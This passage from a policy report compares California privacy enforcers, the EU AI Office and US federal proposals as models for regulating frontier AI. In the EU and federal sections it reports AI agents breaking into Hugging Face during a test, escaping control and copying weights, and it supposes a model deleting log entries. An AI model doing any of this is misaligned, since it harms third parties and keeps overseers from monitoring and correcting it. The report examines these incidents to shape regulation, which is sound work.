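Both enforcers usually take one to two years per case, and neither is clearly quicker. A company can normally fix its opt-out system in a few weeks. The Lyft settlement, for example, came from a review of location data that the Attorney General began in March 2025, according to Hunton's *California AG Announces $1.8 Million Settlement with Lyft for CCPA Violations* (2026). The LocateSmarter case was faster, partly because the company had missed a registration deadline, which is easy to prove.

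From March 2025 to November 2026, the agency concluded the ten cases in the table, while the Attorney General concluded six. The agency has also brought 17 actions against data brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The agency's higher output is roughly what one would expect from an office that works only on privacy.

Starting the agency took much longer. Voters approved it in November 2020, but the law didn't let it enforce the new provisions until July 2023, a date quoted in *CA Chamber of Commerce v. CPPA* (2023). It issued its first CCPA fine, against Honda, 20 months later, more than four years after the vote. The Attorney General could enforce the original CCPA from July 2020 and reached the Sephora settlement 25 months later, so the agency was slightly quicker once it was allowed to start. If California created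 an AI regulator in January 2028 and it took as long to go from approval to a first fine, that fine would come in 2032.

The gap mattered less in privacy because the Attorney General could act in the meantime. The Attorney General settled with Sephora, DoorDash and Tilting Point before CalPrivacy had fined anyone under the CCPA. This is a good reason to leave a general prosecutor with full powers when creating a specialist agency, at least until the agency has staff and rules.

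### Penalties

The Attorney General's penalties total about $22.9 million across nine cases, compared with $9.6 million across ten for the agency. General Motors accounts for more than half of the Attorney General's total. The other eight cases come to $10.1 million, close to the agency's total. The Attorney General's median penalty is also higher, at $1.4 million compared with about $770,000 for the agency.

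Some of this difference comes from the choice of targets. The agency has pursued a few small companies, and the Attorney General has mostly pursued well-known ones. The Attorney General can also seek a second set of penalties for the same conduct by adding claims under the Unfair Competition Law, as he did against Lyft and General Motors.

The legal maximum seems to matter little for either enforcer. According to Benesch's *California Keeps Its Foot On The Gas* (2026), CalPrivacy found that Polaris, an off-road vehicle maker, committed at least five violations each time someone who had opted out visited its website. At $2,500 per violation, only 73 visits would account for the whole fine. The amount depends on what the enforcer judges to be fair and what the company will agree to.

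General Motors earned about $20 million nationwide by selling drivers' data to two brokers, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). If a tenth of that came from Californians' data, the company gained $2 million from them and paid a penalty more than six times as large. By Shavell's reasoning, the penalty would have deterred the sales if General Motors had expected at least a one in six chance of paying it. The company could have thought the chance was lower, because drivers had no way to see the sales happening.

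The case against Filson, a clothing company, shows how an enforcer can deal with Shavell's second factor, ability to pay. CalPrivacy accepted confidential financial evidence that Filson couldn't afford a fine of several million dollars and settled for $217,987. It also ordered Filson to stop sharing visitors' data with advertising companies within 30 days and not to resume until it could certify that it complied with the law. Such an order works even against a company that has no money to pay a fine. A judge could have issued the same order, but the agency didn't have to go to court.

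### How technical the cases were

Most of the breaches were simple. On Hertz's Dollar and Thrifty websites, advertising cookies appeared to be switched off, but they switched on again if a visitor closed the window with the "X" instead of clicking "Save Changes". At Polaris, clicking "Decline All" activated an advertising tracker. *Takeaways From CalPrivacy’s Four November Opt-Out Actions (And Minnesota’s First)* (2026), by Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm that advises companies on privacy, calls these basic failures and notes that the companies were using fairly standard technology.

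CalPrivacy has research technologists who help its lawyers investigate, and it credits two of them in its announcement about Hertz and Filson. Their expertise probably makes it easier to check many websites and to write detailed orders, with requirements that a lawyer working alone might not think of. Hertz, for example, must now test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and mobile devices, including in the version of the website that its engineers use before publishing changes.

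But the Attorney General's cases were at least as technical. His investigators found that opting out in one Disney streaming app might apply only to that service on that device, even when the user was logged in to an account that covered several. Disney's online form stopped sharing through the company's own advertising system but not through other companies' code embedded in its websites and apps, according to Mondaq's *California's Record-Setting Enforcement Signals Heightened Privacy Oversight* (2026). Investigators had to trace data across several services, devices and advertisers to establish this.

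The Attorney General's office has specialists for this work in its own Privacy Unit, so it doesn't rely on general lawyers. The San Francisco district attorney thanked the unit when the General Motors settlement was announced. California could build a similar unit for AI within the Attorney General's office, as SB 69 proposed. The privacy record suggests that such a unit can handle difficult cases, though probably fewer than a separate agency would.

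The two enforcers also worked together on the General Motors case. CalPrivacy began examining data from internet-connected cars in July 2023, while the Attorney General was running a separate privacy sweep, according to Perkins Coie's *Full Steam Ahead*. In 2024 the New York Times reported that car companies were sharing people's driving data with insurers. The Attorney General and four district attorneys then investigated with the agency's support. General Motors must now send its privacy assessments to all of them, so the agency's specialists can check whether it is keeping its promises.

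CalPrivacy had been in contact with General Motors before the newspaper published its story. It is unclear from the Attorney General's account whether the agency already knew about the sales. If it didn't, a specialist regulator was looking at the right industry and still missed a practice that the company was hiding.

### The rules on automated decisions

CalPrivacy's rules on automated decision-making are a fair test of whether agencies adapt faster than legislatures, because the rules cover some uses of AI and the agency had clear authority to write them. Proposition 24 required the agency to give people the right to opt out of automated decisions and to find out how companies make them.

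| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Nov 2020 | Voters approve Proposition 24 |
| Jul 2022 | Deadline for the final rules Proposition 24 requires |
| Nov 2023 | Agency publishes its first draft on automated decisions |
| Nov 2024 | Board votes to begin formal rulemaking |
| Apr 2025 | Newsom urges the Board to narrow the rules |
| May 2025 | Board narrows them |
| Jul 2025 | Board adopts the final version |
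| Sep 2025 | The state's Office of Administrative Law approves it |
| Jan 2026 | The rules take effect |
| Jan 2027 | Companies must comply with the part on automated decisions |

Companies will therefore not have to comply until four and a half years after the original deadline and more than three years after the first draft. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year before that draft, and AI companies have since moved from chatbots to agents.

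The early drafts covered software that helped a person make a decision as well as software that made the decision itself, along with some profiling for advertising and some uses of personal information to train AI. Industry groups objected that the agency was using a privacy law to regulate AI in general. Board member Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, sided with them. In November 2024, he voted against starting the formal process.

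Business groups also objected to the cost. In its economic assessment, the agency estimated that the package, which included rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would directly cost companies about $3.5 billion in the first year. The California Chamber of Commerce and others cited this figure repeatedly. The cost was real, but in the same assessment the agency predicted much larger benefits over the following decade, mainly from less cybercrime. Such predictions are very uncertain, and the benefits would be spread among millions of people who were unlikely to write to the Board.

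Newsom joined the critics in April 2025, warning the agency that the rules could have unintended consequences and impose substantial costs on the state's technology industry. He supported the narrower version the Board was considering. In May the Board removed the provisions on advertising and on training AI from the rules for automated decisions. It also limited those rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in important matters such as jobs, housing, credit and healthcare. Agency staff estimated that the changes would cut companies' first-year costs by more than half.

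Suppose an employer uses software to score 500 job applicants, and a recruiter treats the score as a key factor in choosing 20 of them to interview. The 2024 draft rules would have covered this, but the final rules don't as long as the recruiter understands the score, considers other relevant information and has the authority to overrule the software. If the recruiter simply invites the 20 highest scorers, the final rules apply. An investigator would have to find out what the recruiter did, which is much harder than checking whether the employer uses the software.

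The delay had causes other than CalPrivacy's status as a dedicated agency. Automated decision-making is a hard subject, and CalPrivacy had to hire staff and write other rules first. It finished those rules in March 2023, eight months late. The Chamber of Commerce sued, and the trial judge in *California Chamber of Commerce v. California Privacy Protection Agency* ruled that each of the required rules would be unenforceable for 12 months after it became final. An appeal court overturned this ruling in February 2024. Becerra's office had also gone through formal rulemaking for the original CCPA regulations, and finished about two years after the law passed.

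The rules on automated decisions took 14 months to go from the Board's vote to taking effect, and that was only the formal stage. SB 53 went from introduction to taking effect in about a year, although legislators had already spent much of 2024 arguing over SB 1047. The agency was therefore no faster than the Legislature in this case. It could revise details that legislators would never have had time for, but it took as long as they would have to resolve the politically difficult questions.

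Newsom's intervention can reasonably be defended, because voters elected him and not the Board, and a rule that costs billions of dollars should probably have the support of someone they can vote out. But people who want an AI regulator because it would be free of political pressure will probably get less independence than its founding law suggests. CalPrivacy had a guaranteed budget and a board chosen by four different appointers, and it still cut back its rules soon after the Governor and industry objected.

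### Quicker ways to change the rules

The agency has raised standards faster by settling cases. PlayOn Sports, which sells tickets to high school games, agreed to have its board review its privacy risk assessments and to update them before any important change to how it uses data. The agency's general rules let someone less senior do the review and allow updates up to 45 days after a change, according to Mondaq's *Takeaways From CalPrivacy's $1.1M Settlement With PlayOn Sports* (2026). Like the terms of a prosecutor's settlement, the stricter terms bind only the company that settled, but they let the agency test a requirement before imposing it on everyone.

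A prosecutor has done the same thing with opt-out signals. When someone turned on the signal while viewing a Polaris web page, the company respected it only once the next page loaded. Minnesota's attorney general, who investigated Polaris jointly with CalPrivacy, treated the delay as a violation and settled for $150,000. California's existing regulations give businesses up to 15 business days to process an opt-out and don't specify what should happen while a page is loading. On 6 November 2026, CalPrivacy's Board voted 5–0 to begin writing a rule that would specify this.

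Minnesota took this position first, but only for Polaris. Frankfurt Kurnit considers the proposed California rule an aggressive reading of the law, and companies will be able to make that objection in public comments before the rule binds them. Once it takes effect, it will apply to every business the CCPA covers. That is an advantage over Minnesota's approach, and rulemaking is especially well suited to a narrow technical question that the agency has already met in several cases.

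### What is different about AI

The privacy record doesn't isolate the effect of a dedicated agency, because the timing of enforcement also differed. Until 2023 the CCPA gave businesses 30 days to fix a violation before the Attorney General could sue, so many early violations ended without a penalty. CalPrivacy began enforcing after that right had expired. Companies had also had several years to learn the rules by then, which made it easier to justify a large fine. CalPrivacy's acting head of enforcement said of Hertz, "Businesses have been on notice for years."

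The tables also leave out much of the Attorney General's privacy work. In 2023 Bonta reached a $93 million settlement with Google under general consumer protection laws over its use of location data. That is nearly three times the total for all 19 cases. His Privacy Unit has to divide its time among several laws, whereas CalPrivacy can spend nearly all of its budget on a few. Cases per dollar would be a better measure than the number of cases, but calculating it would require separating the unit's CCPA spending from its other spending.

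CalPrivacy's enforcement also depends on who leads it. The agency issued all ten of its CCPA fines in less than two years, most of them under executive director Tom Kemp. He is leaving in December 2026 (Grande, *CalPrivacy's Executive Director Set To Exit Next Month*, 2026). His successor might bring fewer cases or different ones, just as a new attorney general might.

The biggest difference is how easily an outsider can find a breach. Anyone with a web browser can turn on an opt-out signal, visit a company's website and record which advertisers still receive data. The test takes a few minutes, gives the same result each time and needs no help from the company. A single complaint from a consumer in Placerville started the Tractor Supply investigation. No consumer could report that an unreleased AI model was able to design a pathogen, and even a specialist with full access might miss it.

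General Motors is therefore a better guide to AI than Hertz or FedEx. The company was selling the data out of public view while denying it in its privacy policy. CalPrivacy's new rules address this kind of problem by requiring businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of data from 2026 and to report to the agency from 2028. These reports could show officials where to investigate before a journalist uncovers a problem. But they depend on the company's honesty, and General Motors sold the data despite having an internal compliance programme that should have prevented it.

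Frontier AI developers are also more formidable opponents. An AI developer knows much more about its models than a regulator does, and an order to change how it trains or tests them could cost it billions of dollars. It would have good reason to contest the order and the money to do so. A car rental company doesn't know much more about cookies than a privacy regulator does, and it has little reason to fight for years over the settings on its website.

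Finally, privacy enforcement can be slow and still work. If a website ignores opt-outs for another 20 months, advertisers learn more than they should about some of its visitors, but the state can still collect a penalty larger than the profit. An AI enforcer working at the same pace would often settle a case after the model involved had gone out of use.

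## The European AI Office

The European Union already has a specialist AI regulator of the kind California has considered. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models. The office's first serious test was the attack about three weeks earlier, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the Office in 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The Act gives the Commission exclusive authority over general-purpose models, and the Commission delegates this authority to the Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. Amendments that took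 effect in July 2026, summarised in CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, clarified and widened the Office's role. It now also supervises products that a developer builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

The Office is an expert division inside a much larger body. Unlike California's privacy agency, it has no board and no guaranteed budget, but it has more power over AI developers than any of the Californian bodies would have had.

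Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

### From questions to recalls

| Power | What the Commission can do |
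|---|---|
| Requests for information | Demand documents and explanations by a deadline |
| Evaluations | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so |
| Corrective measures | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Fines | Charge up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that an evaluation can include access to a model's source code. The Commission can fine a provider just for refusing to give information or blocking an evaluation, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can act without first getting a judge's approval, though the provider can challenge its decision in the EU's courts.

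The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of California's SB 53. In the earlier invented example, a developer gained $50 million by skipping a precaution. The prospect of a $600 million fine would outweigh that gain if the developer thought it had more than a one in 12 chance of paying it.

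In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice, with formal powers available if those fall short. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

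### About 40 people

The Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures in a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

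Other counts of the safety unit are slightly lower. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts it at 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* at 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 people as additional staff for the Office, but the number is so close to the others that it may refer to the existing unit. If it doesn't, the Office roughly doubled its monitoring staff in the summer.

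Critics think the enforcement unit is too small. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission to have 160 enforcement staff by 2030. To get there from the current 36, the Commission would have to hire nearly 30 people a year, and more if anyone left. Even if the unit had no staff in mid-2024, it has grown by only about 20 people a year since then.

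Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes much of the slow recruitment to the EU's rigid salary scales, which compete poorly with AI companies' offers. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while it was preparing to enforce the law, so the head of the whole Office ran it as well. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety, though a manager doesn't need to be able to test models.

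The UK's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, hires for technical work similar to the AI Office's. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. A government can evidently recruit AI specialists if it pays well and gives them interesting research. However, the institute can't penalise developers, who give it access to their models voluntarily.

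The Commission had the same problem before August. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Office would secure access, if needed, once its powers began. By June, Anthropic had offered Mythos to the cybersecurity agency. The European system has stronger powers than the British one, though it probably has fewer people able to use them.

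The Office can consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026 according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity and publish declarations of interest. Most are academics, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The panel can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model. It can also assign a question about cyberattacks to members who study them, whereas under SB 813, seven commissioners would have had to cover every use of AI. But the panel's members have other jobs and can't replace staff who read companies' documents every day.

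### Ten months to write a code

The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice. Work on this code is a better test of the Office's speed than the Office's enforcement record, which is only four months long.

The Office held the opening meeting for the Code on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May. By comparison, CalPrivacy took 20 months to go from a first draft of its rules on automated decisions to a final version.

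The comparison makes the Office look somewhat better than it should because the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. The drafters could therefore move faster than an agency writing binding regulations, but they also had reason to keep the largest companies willing to sign.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta refused to sign. Meta argued in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta still had to comply with the law, but the Office had to judge Meta's own methods without an agreed template.

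The Code also covers some incidents that SB 53 leaves out because nobody is hurt. Signatories are expected to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights elsewhere, within five days of learning of them. This could include an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### Changing a threshold without a new law

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the figure in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. The Commission can amend this threshold through a "delegated act", a binding measure that it adopts under powers the Act gives it. The European Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

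In California, by contrast, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes for legislators to make. The European procedure is still political and can't create new duties, but it is much closer to the adaptability Newsom asked for when he vetoed SB 1047.

The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. Suppose a company finds a more efficient training method and builds a model that is good at cyberattacks with 5 × 10^24 operations. The Commission could designate that model, perhaps after an alert from the Scientific Panel, without changing the threshold for other models. A company can also argue that its model should not get the label despite exceeding the threshold.

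These powers help only if the Office notices the model. A company whose model falls below the threshold has no automatic duty to tell the Commission that the model is dangerous, so the Office would have to rely on its own research, the panel or published tests.

### Four months of enforcement

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Commission officials say they are in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents |
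| 2 August | The Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel meets to discuss losses of control |
| 6 November | The Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions |
| 24 November | The Commission has both companies' replies |
| 4 December | The press reports plans for formal proceedings |

The date of the AI Office's first requests comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received the requests, so the date of 29 August in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*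 must be too late.

The Office sent one set of requests to developers of the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, it asked how they prevented people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators, and whether they acted on the evaluators' advice. It sent another set to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

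The documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer, at least for the AI products the Office supervises. The Office can make a more formal demand later.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Office asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

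Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet fined anyone or announced an order to restrict or recall a model.

Axel Voss, a German MEP from the Commission president's party, said in the autumn that enforcement was not at the level he wanted. Four months is a short time to build a case that could cost a company hundreds of millions of euros. CalPrivacy took 20 months to issue its first fine under the CCPA, but delay matters more for AI than for cookies.

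### Does the Act cover a failed test?

The Commission's likely case against OpenAI has a legal weakness. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption puts the incidents outside the Office's authority.

A Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act begins to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

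The second argument seems stronger. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that arise from "development" as well as from sale and use. That duty would mean little if the exemption covered everything developers did before release. OpenAI could reply that the duty covers only models that reach the market, and that the main model in the attack was an internal research model. But Stan reports that the other model involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already available in Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for it.

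Bonta doesn't face this difficulty in California because neither the Unfair Competition Law nor public nuisance law exempts AI research. He can argue directly about what OpenAI did and promised. A specialist law can give its enforcer precise powers but exclude the conduct that turns out to matter most. EU legislators could close the gap by applying the incident and security duties to internal tests of any model that could do serious damage if it escaped.

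### Pressure from Washington

The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade relations, so if it fined OpenAI, it would have to deal with any retaliation against European exports. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The New York Times reported that commissioners hadn't yet decided whether to step up AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical drawbacks of acting alone, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The newspaper also attributed slow implementation to tight budgets and worries about competitiveness.

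The Commission says it will enforce the Act anyway. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Regnier said in September it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Virkkunen also promised to continue enforcement despite American opposition. The Google fine is some evidence that the Commission will follow through. But threatening to recall a model is easier than recalling one, and the Commission hasn't yet had to choose between pursuing a major AI case and avoiding a trade dispute.

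The Office also faces a less obvious pressure because it promotes AI as well as regulating it. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, only two of which have titles about safety or compliance. Others promote innovation, robotics and the use of AI in healthcare. Aviation regulators have also had to protect the public while promoting an industry. The same managers may have to ask OpenAI to cooperate on European investment and to provide evidence that could lead to a fine.

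A separate agency with a fixed budget would reduce this conflict. It would still face political pressure, as CalPrivacy did when it retreated on automated decisions, but the Commission would have to overrule the agency openly.

### Relying on what companies report

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the companies had reported incidents as the Act required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and the companies themselves didn't always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

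Three European policy groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves. They therefore wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

In response, the Commission is building secure test environments where it can examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also opened a whistleblower channel through which employees and contractors can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

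In the invented case of the deleted log entries, European evaluators could have run disguised tests themselves, and an outside tester could have reported the failed ones with more protection than SB 53 gives contractors. But neither the tests nor the reports would reliably reveal an escape that nobody inside the company had noticed. To catch that, the Office would need to require better monitoring or inspect the developer's test systems before something went wrong.

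Members of the public can contribute less. Help Net Security notes that the Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Businesses that build products on those models can complain about the provider through a separate channel, and they may notice problems that the Office's own tests miss.

### What a prosecutor could not have done

The EU has no equivalent of a state attorney general, but California's is a useful comparison. Faced with the same incidents, an attorney general could have subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, but would have found it much harder to justify questioning more than 30 companies on three continents, most of them not suspected of an attack, within about three weeks of gaining the power to do so.

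A prosecutor also couldn't have ordered an evaluation of a model, set a new threshold for which models the law covers, or told a company to withdraw a model from 27 countries. Bonta has to ask a judge for any order against OpenAI.

Bonta says OpenAI told his investigators little, and he would have needed a court to get more. The Commission, by contrast, can fine a company up to 3% of turnover for giving incomplete information in response to a formal demand, and can then evaluate the model itself.

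So far, however, Bonta has moved at least as quickly as the Office. His complaint of 16 November gave a figure for OpenAI's losses of control. Ten days earlier, the Commission was still asking OpenAI how many incidents there had been, and OpenAI replied only after Bonta had sued. The Office's advantage lies mostly in powers it has not yet been seen to use, above all the power to test a model without relying on the developer's account of it.

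## The aviation regulator as a model for AI

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that the United States regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require independent tests of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency or government-authorised private bodies could run the tests. The government could then block or reverse a model's release.

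Two years earlier, Anthropic had asked California to eliminate the proposed Frontier Model Division. Amodei says this was because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so early rules would probably have missed the worst of them. He thinks the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model has since shown that the risks are real. But he still worries about rigid rules. Anthropic found with its own safety policy that minor requirements could take up 95% of the compliance effort.

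Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay, and some of its options would create a much weaker regulator than the FAA. One would make the agency sue for every remedy, like an attorney general with technical staff. Another would bar it from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk, whereas the FAA can ground a fleet of aircraft on its own judgement. If a qualified evaluator had enough time and access but wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency could not stop the model even if its own experts disagreed.

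### A federal licence for private auditors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would license IVOs, the private auditors that SB 813 also relies on. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO.

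DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says that the IVOs would check that developers complied with the law and judge whether developers' safety frameworks were adequate.

CAISI would read the IVOs' reports and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. It would leave punishment to prosecutors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, IVOs could refer violations to the United States Attorney General, or to state attorneys general who had opted to receive referrals. An IVO might hesitate to report a paying client, so CAISI should also be required to refer violations it finds in the reports.

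The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, up from its current $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defends the use of private auditors as more agile than a federal regulator. The draft would also protect these auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by models they had audited, so an IVO that missed an obvious danger might lose its licence but wouldn't have to compensate anyone.

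The draft never became a single bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that it would have had to go through as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. They put the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes several important changes:

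- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs, set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review those requirements every year.
- Only "very large" developers would need an IVO to assess their frameworks. These are companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Smaller frontier developers would need only a yearly compliance audit.
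- Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt.
- An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

The third change would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack and many of its other losses of control. Anthropic's framework, written a month before the attack, would not have required this, because it counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The fourth change gives auditors a good reason to report bad news, though it may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing many minor warnings.

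The bill is less adaptable than it looks because the Under Secretary could raise its computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models built with less computing power. The European Commission, by contrast, can lower its own threshold.

BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, says the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power most closely resembles the FAA's power to ground aircraft. It is broader than the power in the rival AI Kill Switch Act, which excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Those limits might have excluded the Hugging Face attack, although Representative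 Ted Lieu introduced the Kill Switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

### What would be left for the states

The June draft would have given state attorneys general more evidence and better remedies. They could have chosen to receive incident reports and IVOs' full audits. They could also have sought injunctions and shared enforcement with the federal Attorney General. Penalties could have reached $1 million a day. In the earlier example of the model that deleted log entries, the developer faced at most $10 million across three states. The federal maximum would have been $60 million if a court treated the developer's misleading statement as a violation that continued for 60 days.

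State legislators would have lost power, however, because the draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulated AI model development for three years. Trahan's office says the draft would have "federalized" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, leaving attorneys general to enforce the national version. California probably couldn't have adopted the baseline standards its Government Operations Agency recommended in November. But the draft preserved general laws and common-law claims, so Bonta could still have brought his suit against OpenAI.

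Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but considered it harmful overall because it would override state laws. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia makes a similar objection in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." On the same panel, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small companies. That argument is stronger for AI products in general than for this bill, since a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford lawyers in several states.

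The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released its full text by the end of November.

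The bill's prospects are uncertain. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but if the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, opposes treating federal standards as a ceiling and is drafting his own testing and auditing bill.

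### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The FAA's worst recent failure involved delegation, which the FRONTIER Act also relies on. The FAA must approve a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets detailed safety standards, which takes thousands of tests and calculations. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check all of them, and for decades federal law has let it authorise private individuals to do some of the work.

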